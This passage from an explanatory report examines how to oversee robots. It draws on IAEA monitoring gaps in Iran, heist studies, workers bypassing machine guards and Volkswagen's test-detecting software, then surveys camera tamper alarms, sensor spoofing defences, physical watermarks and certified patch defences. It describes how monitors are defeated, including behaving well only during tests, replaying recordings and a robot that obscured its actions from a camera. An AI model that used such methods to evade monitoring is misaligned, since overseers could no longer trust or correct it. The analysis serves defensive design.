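In June 2022 Iran announced that it would remove all 27 additional cameras, along with instruments that measured enrichment and the flow of heavy water. The removal did not include about 40 other cameras covered by a separate agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

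A gap matters more for a stock that builds up than for something an inspector can look at later. If a workshop can make at most *r* parts a day and has no camera for *g* days, then

largest possible undeclared production = *r* × *g*.

A workshop that could make 10 parts a day would leave up to 1,800 in doubt after 180 days without a working camera. A new camera stops that number from growing, but inspectors need other evidence to reduce it, such as a physical count, which covers only parts that are still where they can look.

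The IAEA judged in 2022 that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the cameras were back within three to four weeks and the stored data stayed under seal. A longer interruption would require "significantly more stringent safeguards measures". The cameras were not back in time, and IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the agency cannot restore its continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

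Other safeguards continued to work after the IAEA lost its cameras at the centrifuge workshops. Inspectors went on verifying enriched uranium until Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, so the agency could still estimate the stockpile on that date at 9,875 kg. This included 441 kg enriched to as much as 60%, of which it had verified 433 kg, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

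When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) loses surveillance of a site, it requires further checks and does not assume the site was idle. In January 2026 it warned Iran that without reports and access it could not rule out the diversion of declared nuclear material. In February satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels and verify the inventory. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards impracticable.

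Iran doesn't control the satellites that observe it, but they can't see inside tunnels. Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* quotes the view that only inspections can establish the facts. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that Iran had still not let the IAEA into the bombed sites. Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

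Iran carried out the 2022 removal openly, without fooling any camera, and the agency knew at once which questions it could no longer answer. The formal finding of non-compliance in June 2025 concerned undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations, not the removal. In September 2026 the agency's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council.

A warehouse operator can respond much faster. The operator can stop the robots within seconds of losing a camera and, before restarting them, have someone check what they did during the gap. That person can easily find where each robot is now. It is harder to establish whether a robot entered a closed aisle or moved goods that have since left the building, as with the missing centrifuge parts.

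### Patient thieves and late responses

Attacks on nuclear sites are too rare to provide much data, so a team at Sandia, a US national security laboratory, studied robberies instead (Sandia National Laboratories, *Sandia report draws lessons learned from ‘perfect heists’ for national security*). *The Perfect Heist* (Lafleur, Purvis and colleagues, 2015) analyses 23 thefts and attempted thefts of cash, jewels, gold and art, using press reports, books and documentaries to record up to 155 facts about each case.

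Half the theft crews spent at least four months planning, and the average planning time was nine months. Before the 2003 diamond theft in Antwerp, one man rented space in the building for more than two years to study its security. Most crews defeated more than one security measure, but none made significant use of advanced technology.

Insiders were common. The study counts 27, though it uses the word broadly enough to include customers and tenants. Thieves had coerced 11 of them, often by threatening them or their families, and another four did not know they were helping. Only three were existing insiders whom the thieves had recruited. A warehouse robot's software is an insider in the same broad sense, because it has legitimate access to the building and perhaps to the network.

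Thieves defeated the cameras in seven cases. In several others the cameras kept working but only provided evidence for the later investigation. In more than half of the heists, security did not respond effectively until the thieves had left, often because nobody knew about the theft before then. In 8 of the 20 cases with enough information, guards or others responsible for security learned of the heist at one stage but could not respond effectively until a later one.

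The nearest police or external guard post was about 1.1 km away on average, and half the heists lasted at least 1.4 hours, so distance was rarely why responders failed to stop a heist. Some guards had recognised the theft but could not call for help because the thieves had tied them up. An overseer of robots should therefore measure the time from the first sign of trouble until the robot stops, and check that the alarm still reaches somebody if the person at the screen cannot respond.

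Managers also failed to act on warnings. Two years before thieves took art worth about $440 million from the Gardner Museum in Boston, an independent review had recommended an enclosed security station and a second door at the side entrance. The security director had also asked for money to hire more experienced guards, but the museum was short of funds.

These cases can't be used to calculate how often cameras fail. The database would not include robberies that cameras deterred, and cameras may appear often among the defeated measures because most buildings have them.

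### Guards that get in the way

Factory workers bypass safeguards on machines, such as fences, doors that stop the machine when opened, and light barriers that stop it when somebody reaches in. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), reports a survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace safety professionals. Respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had a bypassed safeguard, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently.

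Bypassing varied widely by type of safeguard. Among respondents, 45.4% reported that workers frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as doors, compared with 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which workers generally find less of a hindrance. Workers bypassed safeguards most often during troubleshooting, set-up and repair, when they need to see or move parts that the guard keeps out of reach.

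Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the bypass. In companies where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% in other companies. Accidents due to bypassed safeguards had occurred in 36.8% of the companies that tolerated it and 17.9% of the others. Tolerance may not explain all of the difference, because smaller companies differed from larger ones in several ways, including how much attention they paid to the problem when buying machines.

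The percentages are estimates from people who chose to take part, not results from inspecting machines. They also can't show whether the practice has become less common, although 57.3% of respondents believed it had. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues had earlier surveyed about a thousand experts, who estimated that protective devices were bypassed on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, according to a DGUV summary. But DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) describes that estimate as valid for metalworking firms. The later survey's figure for the wood and metal sector was 39.6%, so the fall to 27.2% may only reflect a wider range of industries.

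At a robot site, the people who weaken oversight may be the staff. If a monitor stops a robot ten times a shift for no good reason, someone under pressure to finish a delivery will be tempted to turn it off. A strict monitor that people disable for an hour a day can provide less protection than a slightly more permissive one that they leave on. Suppose the strict monitor detects 99% of dangerous movements but is off for 10% of the working time, while the other detects 95% and is always on. If the danger is constant, the strict monitor detects

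0.9 × 99% ≈ 89%

of dangerous movements. The real figure could be lower still, because people tend to bypass safeguards during faults and repairs, when the machine may be least predictable. A site can reduce the temptation by providing a safe way to do such work with the monitoring on.

### A car that recognised its test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the closest precedent for a machine that behaves well only during tests. Regulators measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory, running the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected these conditions and fully applied the emission controls. In ordinary driving it weakened the controls, and the cars released far more nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe.

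The laboratory instruments worked correctly, and the verdict was accurate for the scene *x* in front of the sensors. But that scene did not represent how the car behaved elsewhere, so more accurate instruments in the same laboratory would have given the same misleading result.

The discovery came from testing cars on the road instead of in a laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. The university reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, depending on the route. Both had met the standard in a laboratory. The third car, from another manufacturer, generally stayed near or below the limit on the road, so the portable equipment or road driving in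 general was unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

The road tests did not prove cheating, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems and issued a recall in December 2014. California's regulator then tested the recalled cars and found that their emissions were still high. US regulators refused to approve the 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to defeat the test. That month, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars and put their emissions at up to 40 times the limit.

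An overseer of robots could make a similar comparison between behaviour in announced tests and behaviour in ordinary work, using a sensor that the maker does not control. Suppose a robot behaves well in every announced test but breaks a rule on every other shift. If the overseer secretly measures a random 1% of those other shifts and detects every breach it measures, the chance of catching the robot within *n* shifts is

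1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This reaches 95% after about 300 shifts. A robot that breaks the rule on only one shift in ten would take about 3,000. The calculation also assumes that the robot can't recognise the secret measurements, so a tracking device fitted only on inspection days would not be good enough.

Engineers had written the cars' software and the company benefited from the result; the cars themselves had no motive. A robot's maker could have a similar incentive to make its product look safer in a test than it is, so an independent check is worthwhile even for a robot with no tendency to deceive.

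### What carries over from people to robots

The thieves knew what they wanted and could prepare for a camera months in advance. They could also find accomplices and equipment, or give up and choose another building. A pallet robot may have no aim that lasts beyond its current task, so how often people cheat is a poor guide to how often robots would try to evade monitoring.

Robots have other advantages over people. The Antwerp thief had to become a tenant to study the building for two years, but a warehouse robot works on site every day. It can also repeat a movement more exactly than a person can. If a camera has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of missing each pass, a person who walks past three times has about a 0.3% chance of being missed at least once, while a robot that passes 1,000 times has about a 63% chance.

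However, repeated attempts help the robot only by chance unless its training includes information about what the monitoring missed. The overseer can restrict this information, which is harder with a human intruder who remembers every visit. But if developers use one robot's data to train a shared model, the whole fleet might learn from its experience, while most thieves can learn only from their own crew or from public cases.

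The machine guard cases apply to robots better than the heists do in one respect. They don't depend on a desire to defeat security, and neither does training that rewards a robot for avoiding alarms.

### The cases nobody caught

All of these records are incomplete, and they are more likely to miss careful evasions than careless ones. Suppose investigators catch 50 of 100 careless evasions but only 5 of 100 careful ones. Careful evasions would then make up about 9% of the recorded cases, although they were half of all cases.

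The way researchers select cases can bias the results too. Lafleur and colleagues chose most of their heists for being famous, valuable or inventive. Of the heists they could classify as involving insiders or only outsiders, about 86% involved known or suspected insiders. The equivalent share was about 53% in an older database from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, which covered 121 mostly smaller crimes. Large heists may have come to depend more on insiders since RAND's 1980 study, but the choice of cases could also explain much of the difference.

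Surveys record some behaviour that never appears in accident reports. The earlier German study of machine guards also covered 202 bypasses that inspectors had found or that someone had openly pointed out, and the operators were asked what they gained from them. Their answers reveal more about the ordinary reasons for bypassing guards than accident files do, although operators could still hide a bypass or give an acceptable excuse instead of the real reason.

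A site with two different sensors can estimate how many breaches both of them missed. Suppose that in one month a ceiling camera records 40 entries into a closed aisle, a floor scale records 30, and 20 entries appear in both lists. The camera has caught two thirds of the entries that the scale recorded. If it caught the same share of all entries, the total would be

40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the two lists contain only 50 different entries, so about ten went unrecorded. This estimate holds only if the two sensors miss entries independently and neither list contains false alarms. If the same entries tend to escape both sensors, more than ten were missed.

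## Tests of defences

That estimate also fails if one of the two sensors is faulty. A ceiling camera with a covered lens misses every entry, and until staff notice, its record looks as if there had been none. Defences range from simple alarms for a blocked lens to mathematical guarantees about vision models. How well they perform in tests depends heavily on who chose the attack.

### Alarms for a blocked or moved camera

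*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) tests an alarm that compares each new video frame with an average of recent normal ones. Covering the lens removes most of the image's fine detail, and a sudden change of scene shifts its overall brightness. Frames that trigger the alarm never enter the average, so it still reflects normal frames even if the lens stays covered for hours.

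The researchers took video of eight different scenes and altered it by computer to imitate tampering. They also tested a simpler alarm that compares only how brightness is distributed over the picture. Each row shows how often the two alarms went off in 80 clips:

| What happened in the clip | New alarm | Simpler alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Covered lens | 94% | 100% |
| Sudden change of scene | 49% | 100% |
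| Moved or rotated view | 4% | 21% |
| Change of lighting | 10% | 100% |
| Nothing | 4% | 15% |

The simpler alarm goes off every time a camera is covered, but also whenever the lights change, so staff would be tempted to disable it, as factory workers do with machine guards that get in their way. The new alarm goes off as often for an untouched camera as for a moved one, so it can't show whether a camera has been moved. Ma and colleagues did not intend it to detect movement. They also tried a separate check that matches landmarks between frames. It detected every moved view they sampled but also went off in half of the normal clips.

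The new alarm did much worse on cameras that people had physically tampered with. In still pictures from two outdoor cameras, it detected 20% to 39% of obstructed lenses, at most 28% of blurred views and almost no rotated ones. It gave false alarms on at most 1% of normal pictures.

A trained model did better, but only on the camera it was trained on. The researchers adapted an image classifier using two days of video from one camera. On two later days, it detected 89% of tampered frames with a false-alarm rate of 4.9%. On a second camera, it detected no tampered frames at any setting that kept false alarms to 5%. A site would therefore have to calibrate such a model for each camera.

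The tampering in that video was also synthetic. *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection* (2023) explains that the dataset simulates covered, defocused and moved cameras in episodes of five to ten minutes. According to Ma and colleagues, no public dataset has continuous video of physical tampering, so nobody yet knows how well any of these alarms would work on a working site.

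The new alarm produced no false alarms in 9.09 hours of ordinary surveillance video. The same arithmetic that limits the shutdown tests applies here, so this result is consistent with up to 3/9.09, or 0.33, false alarms per hour of video. A site with 20 cameras could still get about 160 a day. The alarm needs little computing power, since one ordinary processor handled 1,270 high-definition frames a second, enough for about 40 cameras.

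Even a perfect alarm of this kind would detect only changes in the view, and a screen in front of the lens that faithfully reproduced the old view would cause little change.

### Sensors that test their own echo

Lidars, radars and magnetic wheel sensors can also test for false signals, because they send out energy and measure what comes back. In 2015 Shoukry and colleagues introduced PyCRA, short for physical challenge-response authentication, which switches the sensor's own signal off for a few milliseconds at random moments. If the sensor still receives a signal during that time, something else is producing it.

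A real sensor takes a moment to fall silent, so PyCRA uses a model of the sensor to predict the fading signal. If *y* is the measured output and *ŷ* the prediction, the alarm goes off when

*g* = average of (*y* − *ŷ*)² > *α*.

The threshold *α* depends on the sensor's normal noise. Control engineers call this kind of test a chi-squared detector, after the statistical distribution that the squared noise follows. An attacker who notices the silence can stop transmitting, but no physical equipment stops instantly, and PyCRA relies on detecting the signal that remains.

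Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, tested this defence on a sensor that measures the speed of a toothed ring from a car. In over 30 experiments, it reliably detected attackers who needed at least 0.5 to 0.7 milliseconds to stop transmitting when the sensor went silent. Sampling the signal three times as fast lowered this threshold to between 0.1 and 0.2 milliseconds, which the researchers considered faster than practical attack equipment could stop. In over 90 further experiments, they used the same silences to identify the false part of the signal, so the sensor could keep reporting the true speed. This usually took 10 to 15 milliseconds.

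They also proved that a weaker signal makes the silences harder to notice. If the sensor reduces its signal by a factor of *β* before going silent, an attacker needs *β*² times as long to detect the change with the same confidence. At half strength, detection takes four times as long. The drawback is that the sensor's own measurements are noisier for a period.

In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) completely bypassed PyCRA's defence, both in theory and in an experiment on a medical sensor that counts drops.

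Later designs, such as the lidar chip with built-in fingerprints, make the sensor's signal unpredictable instead of relying only on silences. In *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, an attack on the prototype made every measurement fail when the fingerprint check was off, and a pedestrian 40 metres away disappeared from the data. With the check on, 73% of the measurements were correct and the pedestrian reappeared. This was a proof of concept, since the designers applied the check afterwards to recorded data.

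*Quantum secured LiDAR with Gaussian modulated coherent states* (2023) describes a lidar that detects spoofing by varying its light randomly and checking the echo for excess noise. Detection improves with the number of pulses, and with two million it is reliable and gives few false alarms. If such a lidar sent a million pulses a second, the check would take two seconds. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel two metres in that time, so the check would suit a periodic test better than an emergency stop.

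An ordinary camera doesn't send out a signal, but a site's lamps can. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) presents LED lighting that switches between two mixtures of colours 15 times a second. People see steady white light, but an ordinary camera records the difference, and software can recover a hidden code from the video. A recording from another place would lack the code. If the code also changed unpredictably, an old recording from the same place would have the wrong one. However, a robot's own cameras may be able to record the code too, which limits the method's use for overseeing robots.

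### Watermarks in a robot's movements

Physical watermarking, which Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed in 2009, adds a random signal to a machine's commands. It defends against replay attacks, in which an attacker records normal sensor data and plays them back later while the machine does something else. The replayed data look statistically normal because they are genuine measurements.

*Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) explains when an ordinary chi-squared detector fails. If the control system is unstable in a certain mathematical sense, replayed data gradually drift from the detector's predictions and reveal the attack. If it is stable, the effect of the old starting point fades and the detector is useless. A random watermark signal solves this problem because a recording contains the response to an old signal, not the current one.

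For a small example, suppose a control room sends a robot speed commands, and a ceiling camera measures how far its speed departs from the plan. Uneven floors and worn wheels cause random departures, *w*, with a standard deviation of 2 cm/s. The control room adds a secret random change, *φ*, to each command, with a standard deviation of 1 cm/s. It then subtracts *φ* from each measured departure:

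live measurement: (*φ* + *w*) − *φ* = *w*, with variance 2² = 4

replayed measurement: (*φ*′ + *w*′) − *φ*, with variance 1² + 2² + 1² = 6.

A prime (′) marks a value from the time of the recording. Variance is the average squared departure, so the control room can average the squared departures and sound an alarm when the result is too high. With 100 measurements, a threshold of about 5.4 gives a false alarm in 1% of tests and detects 74% of replays. Without a watermark, the variance would be 4 with or without a replay, so the test would detect only 1% of replays, the same as its false-alarm rate.

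A larger watermark improves detection but makes the robot's speed less steady:

| Size of random change | Increase in speed variance | Replays detected, 25 measurements | Replays detected, 100 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 cm/s | 25% | 24% | 74% |
| 2 cm/s | 100% | 95% | over 99% |

Waiting for more measurements also helps, but the robot keeps moving while they are collected. The best size for the watermark depends on how much harm the robot could do in a few more seconds.

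The chi-squared test in the example is simple, but better tests exist. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) derives the optimal test for a single measurement, which compares the measurement's probability if the data are live with its probability if they are replayed. Its successor, *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019), also treats the choice of watermark as a trade-off between detection and control performance.

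The control costs in the example are typical of the research. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) tested watermarks that raised a standard measure of control cost by 15%, 45% and 95%. It also found that an ordinary sensor fault set off the chi-squared test but not a test that looked only for the watermark, because the watermark was still present. An overseer who runs both tests could tell some faults from replays.

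Most of this theory assumes that the machine responds in proportion to its commands, which real robots do only approximately. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) gives conditions under which a watermark achieves a chosen level of detection with a limited loss of performance in more general systems. Most of the evidence still comes from mathematics and simulation. For instance, Goyal, Somarakis and colleagues demonstrated their method in *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) on a simplified model of three chemical tanks.

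### Vision models with a guarantee

An adversarial patch can make the software misread a picture that is live and accurate, and neither echoes nor watermarks help against this. Wei and colleagues group the defences against such attacks by whether they clean up the picture first, change the vision model or check its output. Most of these defences are supported only by test results, but certified defences come with a proof.

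The best-known example is PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022. It covers part of the picture with a blank mask, has the model label the picture, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. The positions overlap so that at least one mask hides any patch up to a chosen size. If all the labels match, the software accepts that label. If they differ, it adds a second mask to determine which label to accept. When the model labels a picture correctly under every possible pair of masks, no patch of the chosen size can change the result, whatever its pattern or position.

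Researchers report two figures, which *CertMask* (2025) defines in the usual way. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the system labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which it can also prove that no permitted patch would change the label. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of pictures in 1,000 categories, for square patches covering 2% of the picture. About a quarter of the correct labels therefore lacked this proof.

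The guarantee can cover very few pictures of other kinds. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% of traffic-sign pictures with one model and 4.8% with another. It also made the models slightly less accurate against real patches than having no defence, because they had not been trained on partly covered signs. After training on masked pictures, certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on pictures without patches fell by only 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

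Checking the certificate took 666 runs of the model for each picture, one for each way to place one or two masks from a set of 36. Even testing only the 36 single masks would take 1,080 runs a second for video at 30 frames a second. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues include speed and use of resources among the four qualities they score defences on, because an autonomous machine can't wait long for an answer.

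An overseer may not need the correct label, since a warning is enough to stop a robot. Certified detection guarantees only that a patch can't change the label without triggering a warning, which is easier than guaranteeing the correct label. The method in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) had certified accuracy only 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points below clean accuracy on three image datasets. Before using it, a site would need to know how often ordinary images trigger the warning.

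All these guarantees have a size limit. *CertMask* used patches covering at most 3% of the picture. A pattern on a robot that covers 1% of the picture will cover about 4% when the robot is half as far from the camera, and a certificate for 3% will no longer apply. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that certified accuracy fell almost linearly as patches grew. Its method could still certify between 30% and 57% of pictures for patches 96 pixels wide, but with the weaker guarantee that the correct label stays among the model's top few guesses.

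The certified share is also calculated from test pictures whose correct labels the researchers know. A working camera supplies pictures without labels, and some may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) therefore also tests the defence on patched pictures that fooled the undefended model, and reports the share that the defence both labels correctly and certifies.

These results are for classifiers, but a ceiling camera needs detectors. They also treat each picture separately, while a guarantee about a robot's path through a building would have to cover whole movements. Liu, Guo and colleagues list this extension as an open problem.

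### Sensors that check each other

Cross-checking sensors can reveal an attack that nobody predicted. If the camera shows an empty aisle but a floor scale registers a robot's weight, one of them is wrong. Xiao and colleagues examined three features of modern machines that might limit the damage from a false reading: combining several sensors, continuous feedback control, and AI software that interprets the data. They concluded that each helps but none gives complete protection.

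Combining sensors works because it is hard to deceive several at once, especially if they respond to different kinds of energy. Even two motion sensors of different types usually react to different sound frequencies. But the software that combines their readings may rely mostly on one sensor. Nashimoto and colleagues, whose work Xiao and colleagues discuss, found that false readings from a single sensor could alter the combined result in devices that estimate tilt from three kinds of sensor. The satellite spoofing attack by Shen and colleagues exploited a similar weakness in vehicles.

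Extra sensors also do not help against interference that reaches all of them through shared wiring, which is a physical example of a common-cause failure. It may be better to use the extra hardware as a dummy sensor, which has the same electrical weaknesses as the real one but does not respond to the quantity that the real one measures. In the equation *y* = *f*′(*x*) + *g*(*z*), the dummy measures *g*(*z*) alone, so any strong reading from it shows interference.

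Feedback control makes sensor readings predictable. When a controller commands a robot to slow down, the robot's measured speed should fall, and a large difference from the predicted speed can trigger an alarm. Choi and colleagues built detectors on this principle with a simple linear model of the machine, and Quinonez and colleagues improved them with a nonlinear one. Feedback can also make a false reading more harmful, because the controller acts to correct an error that doesn't exist. A camera stabiliser that receives false motion readings, for example, can shake the camera.

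Checks over time need a fixed reference as well as a limit on sudden jumps. Suppose a monitor accepts any position within 10 centimetres of the one it predicted from the previous second. An error that grows by 5 centimetres a second, perhaps from a badly calibrated sensor, stays within the limit each second but adds up to 3 metres after a minute. If the monitor also compares the position with a floor marker every ten seconds, the comparison will reveal the error by the time the drift reaches about half a metre.

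AI software can ignore some noise, so a crude disturbance of the sensor often doesn't change what the software recognises. But an attack designed to exploit the software's own weaknesses can succeed with a much smaller disturbance.

Xiao and colleagues rate the effectiveness of defences as low, moderate or high, based on their reading of the literature, not a common test. No comparable measurements show how much protection a second sensor adds in general. One of the clearest results from robots is that a second camera angle helped in the simulated tray task. Redundancy also has drawbacks. Adding a spare motion sensor to a drone, for example, means changing both its circuit board and its flight software.

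Some defences act later and stop a dangerous movement whatever caused it. Of the 61 records of defences that Liu, Guo and colleagues collected, 46 cover the robot's actions and only 20 cover its sensors. A check on actions can catch errors that earlier defences missed, but it may be slow or stop the robot too often. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the gain in safety together with the robot's success at its normal task, the delay, the number of interventions and the rate of recovery. They also warn that even a perfect check of a plan is useless if the robot has false information about the world.

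### Attackers who know the defence

A detection rate applies to the attacks that somebody tried. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it, so the rate that matters is the lowest one:

protection = the minimum, over every attack *a* available to the attacker, of P(detection | *a*).

If a monitor detects 95% of one kind of attack and 40% of another, an attacker who knows this will use the second. The average of 67.5% would apply only if the attacker chose between the two at random.

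The history of PyCRA shows how hard it is for designers to find that minimum themselves. Shoukry and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew about the random silences, and even simulated one who got advance notice of them. Their experiments varied how quickly the attacker could respond. The defence failed within about a year, when another team looked for weaknesses that those experiments had not covered. Similarly, fingerprinting in lidars prevented every simulated collision in 2023, but in 2025 an attack designed to defeat it hid pedestrians at long range.

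Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *SoK: A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, describe sensor defence as an "endless cat and mouse game" in which manufacturers patch one published attack after another. They propose treating an attack as a chain of steps, each exploiting a particular component. A designer who blocks every known step has a good chance of stopping a new attack, because it will probably need at least one of those steps.

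Certified defences avoid much of this problem because the proof covers every patch within the size limit, including patches designed to defeat the defence. In the traffic-sign study, the defended models with the improved training labelled 80.9% and 85.7% of pictures correctly despite real adversarial patches, but the researchers had computed those patches to fool the undefended models. Against the worst possible patches, accuracy could be lower, though never below the certified 53.5% and 60.0% respectively.

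Camera tamper alarms have had no such test. Ma and colleagues tested disturbances of different strengths, but nobody in their experiments tried to avoid the alarm. They present the alarm as a way to monitor a camera's condition for maintenance, which is what their results support.

A robot whose training rewards it for avoiding alarms could also adapt to a defence without knowing it exists. A test with a fixed set of attacks, or with a robot that has never trained against the monitor, would not reveal this.

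### When the robot is the attacker

Nearly all of these defences assume that the attacker is an outsider. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude attackers who change the measured quantity, such as someone who holds a flame to a temperature sensor. Yan and colleagues exclude a similar attack with a hairdryer, and suggest that such attacks call for extra functions or several sensors instead of a better sensor design. PyCRA explicitly treats the measured object as trusted.

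This is a reasonable limit for research on sensor hardware, but in robot oversight the object being measured may also be the source of the deception. A robot can change what a ceiling camera records without interfering with the camera, because the robot's position and shape are part of the scene. The robot that held its gripper in front of an object misled people in this way.

The defences differ in how well they would carry over:

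| Defence | Attacker in the tests | With the robot as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Camera tamper alarm | None | Works the same, whoever covers the lens |
| Challenge and response | Outsider who can't touch the sensor | Could detect a false signal, but not a change in the robot itself |
| Physical watermark | Outsider who replays recordings | Can't vouch for the robot's own data |
| Certified patch defence | Anyone, up to a fixed patch size | Guarantee still holds within that size |
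| Cross-checks | Outsider who controls some of the sensors | Needs sensors outside the robot's control |

The watermark fails for on-board data because the robot's computer receives the altered commands and could report a matching response. It can still be useful with an external camera whose video the robot's software can't alter. If the control room makes small secret changes to the robot's speed and sees them in the video, the video is probably live.

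A few defences assume that the robot itself is malicious. Liu, Guo and colleagues mention RoboRebound, which aims to limit how long a group of robots takes to recover from an attack, and blocklists that let a swarm exclude misbehaving members. Another method checks where a robot's claims came from and whether independent evidence supports them. But only 4 of the 61 records cover communication between robots, and these concern robots that mislead each other through messages, not robots that mislead a camera.

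The closest tests of camera-based defences were on robots in training. Re-rendered pictures stopped a simulated arm from opening the wrong drawer, and the tray task used a second camera angle. Both were defences against the robot's own learned behaviour, and neither robot had any information about an overseer. No one has tested either defence against a general-purpose model that knows how the monitoring works.

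## Standards, law and the design of oversight for robots

A site that wants to oversee robots today has to borrow methods from machine safety, which engineers developed for controllers that fail rather than controllers that evade oversight. But a stop circuit that works whatever the controller does will protect against both.

### A stop that the controller can't override

A safety function reduces a risk to people, for instance by stopping a robot when somebody steps in front of it. Engineers keep such functions separate from the controller that runs the machine. The controller can request movement, but the motors get power only if several independent conditions also hold:

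power = *r* × *s* × *e* × *m*.

Each term is 1 or 0. The controller sets *r*, its request to move. The term *s* is 1 when the scanner's zone is clear, *e* is 1 when nobody has pressed the emergency stop, and *m* is 1 when the site's monitor is sending a permission signal. A single 0 stops the robot, and the controller can't change a 0 in *s*, *e* or *m* to a 1. Engineers normally use a live signal for permission and its absence for a stop, so a cut wire also stops the robot.

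A safety laser scanner usually has two outputs, either of which can stop the motors, so one stuck switch does not disable it. A light curtain sends a row of parallel beams across an opening, and the machine stops if anything interrupts a beam. An emergency stop button forces its electrical contacts apart and stays down until somebody releases it.

Engineers express the reliability of safety functions as the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Performance Level d, commonly required for detecting people in front of driverless trucks, requires fewer than one such failure per million hours. Twenty robots running all year accumulate 175,200 hours, so at that limit a site would expect one dangerous failure about every 5.7 years. This figure covers equipment faults, not the chance that a working scanner will measure a misleading scene.

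EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) argues for keeping warehouse safety systems independent of the AI. It is an opinion piece, but the robot dog demonstration supports its argument. Separation has limits, however. A scanner has no information about which aisles are closed, so a robot can enter them repeatedly without triggering it.

### What the technical standards assume

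ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for robot makers and another for companies that build robots into a workplace. The 2025 edition incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share space with people, including limits on contact force and pressure. It also added cybersecurity requirements where a security failure could make a robot unsafe. These requirements address deliberate tampering by an intruder rather than by the AI controlling the robot. A pallet robot falls mainly under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks.

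IEC 61496 covers light curtains, laser scanners and other equipment that detects people without touching them. Manufacturers must show that the equipment copes with internal faults and with ordinary disturbances such as bright lamps. IEC TS 62998, a technical specification with less weight than a full standard, covers safety sensors that don't fit an existing product standard, including combinations of several sensors. Both documents focus on faults and normal surroundings. Equipment that passes a lamp test may also resist some deliberate interference, but the test uses a fixed set of lamps, so it doesn't measure resistance to an attacker that adapts.

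Robots that balance actively need separate rules, because cutting the power makes them fall. Rachman and colleagues note that a strong wind can unsettle a state-of-the-art humanoid. A safe stop for such a robot might mean crouching or putting down its load, which takes working motors and balance software. Its stop function is therefore much harder to separate from its controller.

ISO began work on a standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1, in 2025. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reported in October that humanoids could start working without fences within 18 months, and that the safety standards for this were far from ready. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, with much less work on cybersecurity and standards.

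### The EU Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, turns many of these practices into law. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Some older guides give 14 January because the published text contained an error that the EU corrected within days, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains.

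Its provisions on corruption require a manufacturer to identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its software, legitimate or not. Where appropriate to the risks, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties".

A robot's own control model is not an obvious third party, but several other rules apply whatever the cause of a problem:

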